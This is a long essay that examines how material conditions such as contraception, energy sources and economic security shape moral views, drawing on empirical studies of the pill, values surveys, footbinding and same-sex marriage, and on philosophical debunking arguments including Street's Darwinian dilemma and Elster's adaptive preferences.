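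### The pill or abortion?

Contraception improved while many other things were changing, so economists have looked for women who got access to it at different times for reasons unrelated to their own wishes. They found them in the United States, where young women's access depended on state law. The government approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and it spread quickly among married women. But before the late 1960s, no state allowed a doctor to prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states people were minors until 21. States then began to lower the age of majority or let mature minors decide for themselves. A woman born in Maine in 1951 could legally get the pill at 18, while a woman of the same age in Maryland had to wait until she was 20.

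Goldin and Katz compared college-educated women across states and birth years and concluded that access to the pill led women to marry later and enter professions that required long training. Women made up 10 percent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 percent in 1980. Almost half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30 percent of those born in 1957. A woman on the pill could start a law degree without giving up sex or risking a pregnancy halfway through. And because other people were also marrying later, she could delay marriage with less risk that all the suitable men would already be married.

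Martha Bailey, Brad Hershbein and Amalia Miller used state laws in a similar way in 2012. According to *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access* (Marie and Zwiers, 2023), they found that the pill explains part of the narrowing of the gender gap in the 1980s and 1990s.

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, disagrees. She used statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports to establish when young women in each state could get the pill and when they could get an abortion. Earlier studies had coded the laws inconsistently, she wrote in a 2012 version of the paper, and had not properly accounted for access to abortion spreading at about the same time. With her corrected dates, she found that the pill had no substantial effect on when women married or had children. Access to abortion led many of them to do both later, in her view because it changed what happened to those who became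 pregnant. She still thinks the pill helped cause the sexual revolution by changing whether young women had sex, because trends in their sexual behavior suggest that it did.

In *Power of the Pill?*, Deneault (2024) used Myers's dates to study women's education. With the older statistical method, access to the pill seemed to increase the share of women who finished college, but this result did not hold up with newer methods, which are more reliable when states change their laws in different years and the effects vary. She also found that women's education was already on a different path in some states before they liberalized abortion, so comparing those states with others can't show how the change affected education. Deneault does not claim that the pill or liberalized abortion had no effect. Her results weaken the evidence that the pill sent more women to college, but she did not test Myers's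 findings on marriage and motherhood.

None of these studies measures moral views. Goldin and Katz studied marriage and careers, Bailey and her coauthors studied the gender gap, Myers studied sex, marriage and motherhood, and Deneault studied college degrees. A woman who marries at 27 instead of 22 might still share her mother's views on sex before marriage. Or she might live with a boyfriend in the meantime and come to see nothing wrong with it, but researchers can find that out only by asking her.

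### What surveys of attitudes show

The most direct evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same young women. *Attitudes and Behavior Feedback Loops for Young Women's Premarital Sex* (Eilers, 2024) uses survey records from 788 women in one Michigan county who joined the study at 18 or 19. They reported every week whether they had had sex, and every 12 weeks they said how far they agreed that "young people should not have sex before marriage."

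Women who had sex for the first time during the study reduced their opposition by almost 30 percent between the ages of 18 and 20, compared with 13 percent among those who never had sex. First sex was associated with a larger change than later sex, which suggests that women revise their views after a new experience and change them less afterward. This fits the idea that people justify what they have started to do. But women who were already becoming more tolerant may have been more likely to have sex, so the experience may explain only part of the difference.

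Moral views also influenced behavior, though not consistently. In two of Eilers's four comparisons, stronger opposition made a woman 11 to 13 percentage points less likely to have sex in the following 12 weeks, but in the other two it made no difference. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found a similar influence in a national survey of teenagers from the mid-1990s. They combined eleven questions about religion, pregnancy and what a girl's mother would think into one measure of shame. Among girls who had not yet had sex, those who scored one standard deviation lower on shame were about 5 percentage points more likely to start over the next two years.

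These studies show that practice and moral views affect each other, but they do not show how contraception affected either, because the young women in both studies grew up with it already available. To measure its effect on moral views, researchers would need a survey of attitudes from places where contraception became available at different times.

Changes in people's other views about sex can partly substitute for such a survey. Contraception makes an affair less likely to produce a child, yet Downey finds that nearly all Americans still condemn adultery, almost as many as fifty years ago. Opposition to sex between adults of the same sex, which never carried a risk of pregnancy, has fallen by almost 50 points since 1990. So a lower risk of pregnancy does not always make people more tolerant, and they can become more tolerant without it. A defender of the contraceptive explanation can reply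 that adultery betrays a husband or wife whether or not anyone gets pregnant, so contraception removes only one of several objections to it. This is plausible, but it implies that contraception can change a moral view only when fear of pregnancy was an important reason for holding it.

The survey also suggests that differences between generations explain more of the trend than changes that affected everyone at once. More than 70 percent of people born in 1900 thought premarital sex was wrong, compared with about 10 percent of people born in the 2000s. After Downey accounts for these differences, the remaining changes over time amount to only about 8 points, and some go in the other direction. Disapproval rose between 1980 and 2000, for example, even though contraception was still improving. Downey notes that awareness of AIDS was growing in those years and that the religious right was campaigning.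 AIDS changed the risks of sex, so the rise in disapproval is compatible with the general claim that options affect moral views, but pregnancy alone cannot explain it.

### Doctors who would not prescribe the pill

Sexual morality also affected who could get contraception. In 1960, 30 American states banned advertisements for birth control, and 22 had some general ban on selling it. Massachusetts banned sales to unmarried people until 1972. Some single women got the pill by telling a doctor they were engaged. Marie and Zwiers report Bailey's 2006 finding that states with more Catholics tended to liberalize access later. This makes the American comparisons harder to interpret, because women in states that liberalized early may already have had more permissive neighbors and parents.

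In the Netherlands, the 1911 Morality Law made it a crime to display or offer contraceptives, with penalties three times as heavy if the customer was under 21. So when the Dutch pill went on sale in 1963, its manufacturer presented it as a treatment for irregular periods that had temporary infertility as a side effect. The company had nuns pack the pills because it feared the work might tempt factory workers into immorality. Doctors prescribed the pill mainly to married women whose health another pregnancy would endanger. Parliament voted to repeal the law in 1969, and from 1970 minors could get the pill legally. Over the next five years, the birth rate among minors fell by almost 45 percent.

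Marie and Zwiers wanted to know how much of this the pill had caused. The law changed for the whole country at once, so they compared towns. Orthodox Protestant parties had opposed the repeal, and women who voted for them were about half as likely as other women to use the pill. In each town, the researchers compared women who were 16 to 20 in 1970 with women who were 21 to 26 and had already come of age. They checked whether the gap between the two groups was larger in towns where fewer people voted for the Orthodox parties.

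In parts of the Netherlands where the vote for parties that accepted the pill was about 10 percentage points higher, young women were 12 percent less likely to have a child before 21, and 6 percent fewer married by that age. They were also 28 percent more likely to complete the longest degrees, such as medicine and law, and decades later they tended to live in wealthier households. Abortion did not become legal until 1984 and was uncommon in the 1970s, although some clinics offered it. The Dutch results are evidence that the pill could delay marriage and motherhood without widespread abortion, even if Myers is right about the United States.

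But a woman also needed a doctor to prescribe the pill and a pharmacist to sell it. In a survey from the time of the repeal, Orthodox Protestant and Catholic doctors were about three times as likely as others to say they would never prescribe it to certain groups, such as unmarried women in their late twenties. Marie and Zwiers used the 1971 census to find out how many doctors and pharmacists in each town belonged to these churches. In towns where many did, legal access had no effect on when young women married or had children, or on their later education and wealth.

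Religious doctors often worked in towns where many women wanted the pill. Catholic women took it about as often as women with no religion, while Catholic doctors, most of them men over 40, remained opposed to it. The largely Catholic south of the country had no medical school until 1976, so aspiring Catholic doctors from there had to study further north, and many doctors settled near their university. As a result, some towns with liberal voters had mostly conservative doctors. Doctors chose where to work, so the comparison is not a perfect experiment, but it separates the moral views of the people who wanted the pill from those of the doctors who controlled access to it.

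A few older professionals could keep a new option from women who wanted it and had a legal right to it. If options do shape moral views, the doctors may also have slowed the change in sexual morality in their towns. Marie and Zwiers did not study this, because their records cover births, marriages, degrees and wealth but not opinions. Attitude surveys from the 1970s could help test it if they recorded where people lived. If the doctors did slow the change, then among towns with equally liberal voters, young women should have accepted premarital sex later where most doctors were religious.

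## How far material conditions explain the values of whole societies

Contraception affects a fairly narrow set of moral views. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the archaeologist and historian Ian Morris makes a much broader claim, that the way a society gets its energy determines what its members believe about kings, wives, wealth and killing. Inglehart made a related claim about economic security and had surveys to test it.

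### Three ways of getting energy

In 1982 Morris was on a dig in the Greek village of Assiros when an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man said she didn't have a donkey. Morris now sees this as a typical farmer's answer. In his scheme, foragers, who hunt and gather their food, value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn coal, oil and gas value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence.

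Morris attributes these differences to competition between societies. If one of two neighboring farming peoples learns to obey a king, he can make them dig canals, store grain and serve in an army. After some generations, they have either conquered their neighbors or frightened them into copying the arrangement. Foragers can't easily support a king, because they own little and can walk away from anyone who bullies them. Industrial societies need skilled workers who can move between jobs, so they fall behind if they keep women and commoners out of most jobs. This is selection among existing views, as in the history of slavery, but on a larger scale, because whole societies win or lose.

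Morris cites a !Kung San forager in southern Africa who, when an anthropologist asked about headmen, said that each of them was headman over himself. Peasants who rebelled usually blamed the king's nobles or wanted a better king, and seldom objected to having a king. Morris also estimates that violence caused about 10 percent of deaths among foragers, 5 percent among farmers and less than 1 percent today. These figures measure how often people killed each other, which can change even if their views on killing don't. For example, a strong state can stop feuds between families who still approve of revenge.

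The best evidence for the theory comes from farming societies, because farming began independently in several parts of the world. Egypt, China and Mexico all developed powerful rulers and steep hierarchies, and no shared religion or philosophy can explain that. But industrialization began only once, in northwestern Europe, and spread along with European trade, armies and ideas. In a poll that Morris cites, 98 percent of Britons, 78 percent of Iranians and 60 percent of Indians called equality between men and women important. Either fossil fuels or Western influence could explain why so many people agree.

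The historical record is also thin. Even in classical Athens only about one person in ten could read, so most evidence about what peasants thought comes from twentieth-century fieldwork. Danaher likes the book, but in a review for the technology ethics institute IEET he suggests that its data may be the weakest in any of Morris's popular works.

### Morris and his critics

Morris's book includes replies by four critics. According to Pitetti's (2017) review, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the classicist Richard Seaford argued that democratic Athens was too important an exception to set aside. The historian Jonathan Spence complained that the three types convey nothing of what life was like in any actual society. Morris answered that all scholars simplify, and that how much they should simplify depends on the question.

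That is a fair answer to Spence but not to Seaford, since a theory of farming values should explain why some farming societies had different ones. Morris argues that trading cities such as Athens and Venice imported extra energy and so developed modern values early. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, finds it unclear how importing spices or salted cod would make people egalitarian. He thinks merchants favored open debate and reliable courts because trade rewards initiative, however much energy a city uses. His explanation is also material, but it depends on how people organize their work. Ranalli adds that herding peoples, whom Morris leaves out, conquered farmers in Egypt, China and India and ruled them as a warrior class. Many farming societies therefore had two moralities, and the rulers approved of violence more than the farmers did.

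The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects in the book that values can hold a society together, as Morris needs them to, only if people believe they are more than useful. An outsider can explain a peasant's respect for his lord by its usefulness to the village, but the peasant believes that the lord deserves it. If he thought it was merely useful, he might drop it whenever he could gain by doing so. Korsgaard also distinguishes positive values, which a society actually holds, from real moral values, which people ought to hold, and suggests that the farming age may have been an aberration. In her account, once a few people could accumulate property and power, they had reason to spread beliefs that justified their position, and those beliefs obscured real moral values that people are now recovering.

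Morris replied that the distinction between positive and real values is meaningless. In his view, evolution gave humans some common values, such as fairness, and each society interprets them in the way that works best for it, with nothing further to compare those interpretations against. Ranalli notes that this implies the Taliban's values are wrong only because they are out of date. He objects that Morris confuses the kind of society that wins with the kind one would want to live in. Rome, for example, lasted for centuries while keeping slaves.

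Morris's history is compatible with Korsgaard's distinction, because he can present it as a history of positive values. But the distinction undermines his further suggestion that philosophers are wasting their time looking for one correct set of values, because a history of what people believed can't establish that by itself.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that competition explains recent changes in values. In *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that explanation for foragers and farmers, who were so poor that a small disadvantage could wipe out a group. But industrial societies have existed for fewer than a dozen generations, and most of their members are too rich for a lack of material wealth to eliminate them. He thinks the same people change their values as they get richer, without one society having to replace another.

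### Growing up secure

Inglehart thought that people form their values before adulthood and give most weight to whatever was scarce in those years. A woman who went hungry as a child will tend to put safety and a steady income first for the rest of her life, even if she becomes rich. Her daughter, who has never gone hungry, can take these for granted and care more about choosing her own way of life. Inglehart called this a shift from survival values to self-expression values. He and the political scientist Pippa Norris applied the same reasoning to religion. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (2026) explains that their theory attributes secularization to economic development, which relieves the hardships that religion helps people cope with.

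If Inglehart is right, values should change about a generation after living standards rise, and the gap between old and young should be widest where growth was fastest. The World Values Survey, which grew out of a European survey in 1981, lets researchers check this by asking samples of adults in many countries the same questions every few years. The scale for survival and self-expression combines answers on topics such as happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions and whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. A separate scale, from traditional to secular values, covers religion and deference to authority. *Exploring the Unknown*, which tried to predict the values of countries not yet surveyed, reports that these two scales account for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty questions.

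That figure shows only that the answers go together, not that wealth explains half of the variation. Across countries, income per head and self-expression values usually correlate at about 0.7 to 0.8. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so income can statistically account for roughly half to two-thirds of the differences between countries on this scale. Income's own effect is probably smaller, because rich countries also tend to be more democratic and better educated, and many have a Protestant past.

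Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used surveys from 65 societies to separate the effects of wealth on values from those of history. They found that development goes with more tolerance, trust and political participation, but that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past also has a lasting effect. People of different religions in the same country differed much less in their values than people in different countries. They concluded that schools and the mass media pass on a national culture to everyone, including people who don't share the religion that shaped it.

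### Which came first

A correlation between wealth and values could also arise because tolerant, trusting societies grow faster. *Cultures and Persons* (2019) describes how the political scientist Christian Welzel tested both directions in 49 countries. He found that rising wealth predicted a rise in what he calls emancipative values, which resemble self-expression values, and that rising emancipative values predicted growth in wealth. But many countries had not taken part in the early surveys, so he estimated their missing scores by projecting later trends backward. If a country's values had jumped in a particular decade, this method would have hidden the jump.

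*Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (2020) was less favorable to Inglehart. It found that secular and cosmopolitan values predicted later growth in income, schooling and democracy, but that this growth did not predict later changes in those values. To estimate values before the first surveys, it used the answers of people born in earlier decades as evidence of what their societies valued when they were young. This method works only if adults keep the values they grew up with. Inglehart also assumes this, and attitudes to homosexuality give strong reason to doubt it.

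### Problems with the survey

A survey question can mean different things in different places. A villager may take "most people" to mean her neighbors, while someone in a large city thinks of strangers, so their answers about trust are not comparable. A Russian review of the research, *World Values Survey*, also questions whether the items on the survey's scales go together consistently. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods concluded that the scales are not comparable beyond a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and his colleagues replied that even if the items fit together differently from place to place, a country's average can still be informative because it predicts things outside the survey, such as how democratic the country is.

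Another problem is that the scales count acceptance of homosexuality as a sign of self-expression or emancipative values. A researcher who explains support for same-sex marriage by a rise in those values is partly using the attitude to explain itself.

If wealth changes values directly, richer people should also be more liberal than poorer people in the same country. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) quotes Hanson's observation that richer nations are more liberal than poorer ones, but richer people within a nation are not. Inglehart's defenders can answer that values depend on childhood security rather than current income, and that a welfare state or a low crime rate protects rich and poor alike. This would explain the pattern, but it also makes the effect of security harder to separate from the effects of everything else that people in one country share.

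Concern for the environment is another awkward case. Inglehart classed it among the values people adopt once they are secure, but *Environment or economy?* (2026) cites evidence that people in poorer countries share it. A farmer whose well is drying up, for example, may need to protect the environment to survive.

### Countries are drifting apart

*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) found that countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of 40 survey questions between 1981 and 2022. If industrial life pushed every society toward the same values, these differences should have shrunk as countries developed. Answers diverged most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, mainly because rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period, as Inglehart would expect. But geographical distance became a better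 predictor of differences in values over time, so neighboring countries were growing more alike even as values diverged worldwide.

Inglehart's theory can accommodate some of this, because if rich countries change first, the gap will widen until the others catch up. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026) proposes instead that modernization may strengthen whatever values a society already has. For example, one family might use a higher income to rent the grandmother her own apartment, and another to build a house where three generations can live together. Both have more options, and each uses them to live more fully by its own values. Only Inglehart's theory implies that the gap should eventually close.

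Everyday manners have changed too. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) links differences between societies to how individualistic their morality is. People with an individualistic morality can be expected to tolerate more behavior that others find vulgar, but not more inconsiderate behavior. The study mentions several theories of what drives such changes, including one in which ideas spreading between countries are the main cause.

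The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and runs through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. In Greece, the research organization diaNEOsis reports more interest in politics in 2025 than in the previous wave. This would fit a move toward self-expression but might only reflect recent events. The Dutch data may be more useful because they come from a panel that questions the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026, as Mark Boukes describes in *World Value Survey*.

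### Similar economies, different morals

The Czech Republic and Poland are neighbors with a communist past and fairly similar incomes. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2017, 65 percent of Czechs but only 32 percent of Poles favored legal same-sex marriage. Most Czechs have no religion, while the great majority of Poles are Catholic. The difference between Vietnam and South Korea is even harder to explain economically. South Koreans earn roughly eight times as much per head, yet in Pew's 2023 surveys about 65 percent of Vietnamese and 41 percent of South Koreans supported same-sex marriage. South Korea's large and politically active Protestant minority may be part of the reason.

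Views can also change quickly while options stay much the same. In 1996, 27 percent of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The share was 60 percent in 2015 and 71 percent in 2023. Earlier inventions such as contraceptives and washing machines can't explain why support more than doubled in two decades, since they were already common in 1996. They might explain why the demand for same-sex marriage arose in rich countries in the late twentieth century. Contraception separated marriage from having children, and appliances made it less of a division of labor, so it arguably became harder to say why two men or two women should not marry.

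The change was also too fast for generational replacement to explain. The sociologist Dawn Baunach, who studied American surveys from 1988 to 2010, found that most of it came from people changing their minds as adults. Inglehart and two coauthors responded in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2017) that security slowly increases tolerance until most people around a person are tolerant, when pressure to conform starts to favor it. This is plausible, but it attributes the speed to social pressure and doesn't predict when a country will reach the turning point.

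### What rival causes predict

Each of the main explanations implies something about when views should change and who should change first.

| Cause | When views should change | Who should change first |
|---|---|---|
| New options | Soon after an alternative becomes affordable | People who found the old practice hardest to give up |
| Growing up secure | About a generation after living standards rise | The young, in countries that got rich early |
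| Argument | After a new argument or fact reaches people | People who read and debate, whatever their income |
| Social movements | After campaigners organize | People in places where campaigners are strong |
| Honor | When outsiders whose respect people want begin to despise the practice | The group whose reputation is at risk |
| Religion | When a church changes its teaching or loses members | Members of that church, or those who leave it |
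| Contact | As people get to know members of the group | Friends and relatives of its members |
| Ideas from abroad | At about the same time in many countries | Countries with the closest foreign ties |

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Appiah makes the case for honor using Chinese foot-binding as well as duelling. Families had bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, and critics had long pointed out that it was painful and crippling. Then the practice ended within a few decades. In Ding county, in northern China, 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of those born after 1919 did. Since the arguments were old, Appiah thinks something else must have changed. Educated Chinese had learned that foreigners despised the custom, and they came to see it as a national disgrace.

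The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give a material explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), based on interviews with 1,800 elderly women. They argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it died out when factories made this work worthless. If honor ended the custom, as Appiah argues, it should have ended first among educated city families, but if Bossen and Gates are right, it should have ended first where factory yarn replaced homespun. Appiah's explanation fits the reformers, and Bossen and Gates's fits villagers who had never met a foreigner. But foreign critics and factory yarn both came in through the ports, so even reliable dates for when footbinding ended in each district might not show which explanation is right.

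The evidence on same-sex marriage allows sharper comparisons, because legalization is itself a new option and American states gained it in different ways. Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues (2019) found that after states legalized same-sex marriage themselves, antigay bias there fell about twice as fast as before, but bias rose in states that had to accept same-sex marriage after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. The difference apparently depended on whether people felt that their own state had chosen legalization.

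There is better evidence that knowing gay people changes views. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who knew someone gay or lesbian rose from 61 percent in 1993 to 87 percent in 2013. The sociologist Daniel DellaPosta (2018) followed the same Americans from 2006 to 2010 and found that those who already had a gay acquaintance at the start became more supportive afterward, which is harder to explain by gay people coming out mainly to tolerant friends. Campaigners had also urged gay people to come out, so the effects of contact and the movement are hard to separate. Politics matters as well. According to Gallup, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, although nobody had lost an option over that period.

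### How much options can account for

Material conditions probably explain at most about half of the variation between countries in average self-expression values, because the correlation with income also includes the influence of values on growth and of anything else that rich countries have in common. They explain a much smaller share of the variation between individuals. For example, if a fifth of the variation in people's answers is between countries, and income explains half of that but almost none of the variation within countries, then income explains about a tenth of the total.

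Material conditions explain long-run differences better than particular changes. They help explain why no large farming empire gave women the vote, and why the campaign for same-sex marriage began in rich countries. They do little to explain why Czechs and Poles disagree, or why American opinion changed when it did.

More surveys of the same kind would not settle how much of the relation is causal, because wealth, schooling, democracy and foreign influence tend to reach a country together. The most informative evidence would come from places where one of these arrived without the others. The Gulf states became rich from oil within a generation, with little industry and no democracy, and remained much more conservative about sex and religion than Western countries with similar incomes. This suggests that wealth alone is not enough to make a society's values more liberal, but it does not show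 whether industrial work, schooling or political freedom makes the difference.

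## Whether a material cause discredits a moral view

Suppose a historian shows that most people in a country came to accept premarital sex because contraception had made it less risky. A neighbor who still thinks it is wrong may say that the others discovered nothing and merely got used to a new product. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to take support away from a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Applied to options, the argument has three premises:

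1. People hold the view because their options changed.
2. They would have come to hold it whether or not it was true.
3. A belief with such a cause is not justified.

If all three are correct, these people are not justified in holding the view. It may still be true, since a person can be right by luck.

The history supports the first premise only in part. Some people held the view before the option arrived, as Quakers did in opposing slavery, so an argument against the later converts does not apply to them. An explanation of why a view became common also may not explain why a particular person holds it. A woman may live in a country where the pill made people more tolerant, but be tolerant herself because she has thought about the arguments.

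The older moral views had causes too. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, mentions the German peasants who rebelled against their lords in 1524–25. The authorities killed about 100,000 of the estimated 300,000 rebels. If force helped keep the old hierarchy in place, its long acceptance is poor evidence that it was right. Someone who uses causes to discredit only the views she dislikes has to explain why those causes are worse than the causes of the views she accepts.

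### Whether the view would have spread anyway

The best-known defense of something like the second premise is Street's (2006) evolutionary argument against realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She defines realism as the view that some things are good or right independently of what anyone values or would value on reflection. Natural selection favored ancestors who cared for their children and returned favors, and this has strongly influenced what people value now. Street asks realists how that influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

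If evolution's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were mostly correct. Street compares letting evolution shape our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist has to say that ancestors who could recognize moral truths left more descendants. Street thinks biologists have a simpler explanation, which doesn't need moral truths. Creatures that looked after their young left more descendants whether or not looking after them was truly good.

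A realist may answer that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can test our values only against our other values, and that evolution influenced those too.

She adds that one could make the same argument about any other cause whose influence is extensive enough to put most of our values in doubt and is best explained without moral truths. Changes in options don't seem to have such extensive influence. The pill may have changed what people thought about sex, but it did not give them the belief that cruelty is bad or that promises matter. They can use those beliefs to ask whether premarital sex wrongs anyone. The sailor's answer therefore works better for changes in options than for evolution.

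The second condition fails for some views, because a new option can change the facts that make an act right or wrong. If premarital sex was wrong partly because it often produced a child whom nobody could support, contraception removed part of what was wrong with it. People who then became more tolerant were responding to a relevant fact, and they would have had no such reason to change their view if contraception hadn't worked. The cotton gin gave white Southerners no comparable reason to view slavery more favorably, because it made slavery more profitable without making it less cruel.

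The second premise is also hard to interpret. If slavery is wrong, it is presumably wrong everywhere, so it is difficult to imagine a world exactly like ours except that slavery is acceptable. A debunker can avoid this problem by claiming instead that the same process would have led people to the opposite view if their interests had been different, which fits the planters fairly well.

### Replies from realists and antirealists

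Some realists defend the idea, which Street rejects, that people's moral attitudes track moral facts. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to this idea fail, so it may be true. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune, 2011) argues that realists can live with Street's dilemma whether a certain moral claim is true or false. For example, if it is true that pain is bad, evolution pushed us toward a truth by making us avoid pain, even though our ancestors never perceived that truth. If it is false, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist should admit it. Neither reply tells us much about the effect of people's options. Even if natural selection gave people some sense of right and wrong, changes in their options, such as those caused by the price of cotton, need not have improved it.

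Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets it out, if evolution undermines independent reasons for action, it must also undermine independent reasons for belief, which seems absurd. Street herself thinks the argument can be extended to reasons for belief. The reply is awkward for debunkers who don't accept that extension, because their third premise is a claim about what people have reason to believe.

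Street's own solution is to give up independent moral truths. On one version of this idea, a moral judgment is true for a person if she would still make it after making all her values consistent with one another and with the facts. The judgment's origin then does not count against it. A man who thinks he may treat outsiders worse can still be mistaken, because his view might not survive that process. Someone who denies that there are any moral facts would say that neither the slaveholder's moral view nor the abolitionist's was true. The debunking argument then affects both views equally, though she can still ask which of them relied on false claims about Africans.

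*Genealogy beyond Debunking*, which discusses Nietzsche's history of morality, distinguishes arguments against moral properties in general from arguments that particular moral claims have gone off track. Histories of technology are more useful for the second kind of argument. A debunker who uses them this way has to say what kind of cause leads people astray.

### Evidence and reward

A girl may believe Pythagoras's theorem only because a school opened near her village. Her belief is still justified, because the school showed her a proof. Trains affected some people's moral views in a similar way. Smyth describes working-class women in northern Britain in the late nineteenth century who heard about the feminist movement in London and, unlike their grandmothers, could take a train there to join it. The railway was a material cause of their beliefs, but it worked by putting them in touch with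 other people and their arguments.

A cause is more suspicious when it rewards people for reaching a particular conclusion, but even then it does not always discredit the belief. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that tracing a value to an important practical need, unlike tracing it to a sinister motive, can support it. For example, people who hunt together need to rely on each other, and knowing this does not make keeping one's word seem less admirable.

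The third premise is therefore too broad. The main reply to the debunking argument is that a change in options can remove a reward for self-serving belief as well as create one. When a moral view spreads, one can ask whether people gained something by adopting it or lost a self-interested reason to keep their old view.

### Two machines

The first case is a machine that makes forced labor more profitable, as the cotton gin did. Suppose a planter had a 95 percent chance of approving of slavery if it was acceptable and a 90 percent chance if it was wrong. His approval is then very weak evidence, because it raises the odds that slavery was acceptable by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. The debunker's second premise is the extreme case, where the two chances are equal. Condemnation by a planter is much stronger evidence. He had a 10 percent chance of condemning slavery if it was wrong and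 a 5 percent chance if it was acceptable, so his condemnation doubles the odds that it was wrong.

If a machine makes forced labor unnecessary, a landowner loses little by admitting that he has wronged his workers. Suppose the chance that he approves of forced labor then falls to 80 percent if the practice is acceptable and 30 percent if it is wrong. If he condemns it, the odds that it is wrong rise by a factor of 70/20, or 3.5. Nobody can measure such chances for a real moral view, but the example shows why two beliefs partly caused by machines can deserve different degrees of trust.

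The tractor is the nearest historical case, though it replaced cheap and often coerced labor, not slavery. By this test, the milder racial attitudes in the former slaveholding counties that mechanized fastest are more credible, because the people who formed them had less reason to deceive themselves.

Losing a reason to excuse a practice doesn't give anyone a reason to examine it. A farmer with a new tractor may stop thinking about the workers he has dismissed. New rewards can also replace old ones. British campaigners against the slave trade improved their own reputations, and their country's, after the American War of Independence. We therefore have to count the rewards on both sides, which in this case leave some doubt about the campaigners and much more about the planters.

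Enslaved people are the hardest case for the test, since nobody had a stronger interest in condemning slavery. If we discounted every judgment that served the person who made it, we would have to discount theirs. Smyth rejects the idea that self-interest simply distorts moral belief, because angry people defending themselves did much to bring about the modern concern for the oppressed. He quotes a letter from the Haitian revolt telling the colonists that their only right over the enslaved came from being "stronger and more barbaric." Whoever wrote that had an interest in the matter but also knew what it was like to be whipped. Interest seems to discredit a judgment when it gives people a reason to ignore something, which was far more true of slaveholders than of the people they enslaved.

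### What disinterested people miss

People with nothing at stake in a question often know very little about it. A Londoner with no money in sugar was less biased than a planter, but she had probably never met a slave or seen a plantation.

After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labor would mean in practice. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Elizabeth Anderson (2014) argues that freed people fought over the terms and in every case ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on the basis of moral arguments alone. These abolitionists were disinterested enough to see that slavery was wrong, but they did not know what a person needs to be free after it ends.

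Another objection is that people may not keep a moral view once it requires a sacrifice. Someone who has never had to choose between a principle and her income cannot be sure which she would keep. British families, for example, condemned slavery but bought more slave-grown sugar once it became cheaper. This is a reason to doubt how firmly they held the view, but not whether it was correct, since people can abandon a correct view when acting on it becomes expensive.

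### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by unknowingly adjusting what they want to what they can have. He distinguished this from deliberate self-discipline, as when someone who can't afford wine trains herself to enjoy water, and from learning, as when someone lives in both the city and the country and finds she likes the country better.

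If people's preferences adapt to their options, the contentment of people with few options is weak evidence that others treat them well. The Greek farmer's wife who walked beside her husband's donkey may have thought this was how things should be, but she had probably never had much choice. Moral views could adapt in the same way. A woman who cannot get contraception may come to admire abstinence, and her granddaughter, who can, may find abstinence pointless, possibly without either of them having learned anything.

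Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learned ones by asking what happens when the options change back. If someone gives the fox a ladder and he wants the grapes again, his dislike of them was adaptive. A person who has learned something should keep her new preference even after her old options return.

Whether a moral view outlasts the conditions that produced it is a poor test of whether people learned something or only adapted to their options. The racism that slaveholders developed outlived slavery by generations, but that doesn't show that white Southerners had learned something. If contraceptives disappeared, people might start to disapprove of premarital sex again, but that could be a sensible response to the greater risk of pregnancy rather than a sign that their tolerance had only been an adaptation.

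Asking people what they found out that changed their minds may not reveal why they changed them, because people are good at finding reasons afterward. The young women in Eilers's Michigan study became less opposed to premarital sex after having it for the first time. Some may have learned that it did them no harm, and others may have wanted to go on thinking well of themselves, but both groups could give an interviewer the same answer.

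### Safety and concern for outsiders

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Buchanan and Powell call a morality inclusive if it extends full concern to strangers, foreigners or animals. They describe such a morality as a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people are fairly prosperous, healthy and safe. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds "luxury good" a strange term for this idea.

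Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing, because armor slows them down and takes energy to grow. Buchanan and Powell use this as their model. They think people become hostile to outsiders when they grow up among signs of danger, such as infectious disease or fierce competition for food. In safer surroundings, people can risk trading with outsiders and may come to care about them.

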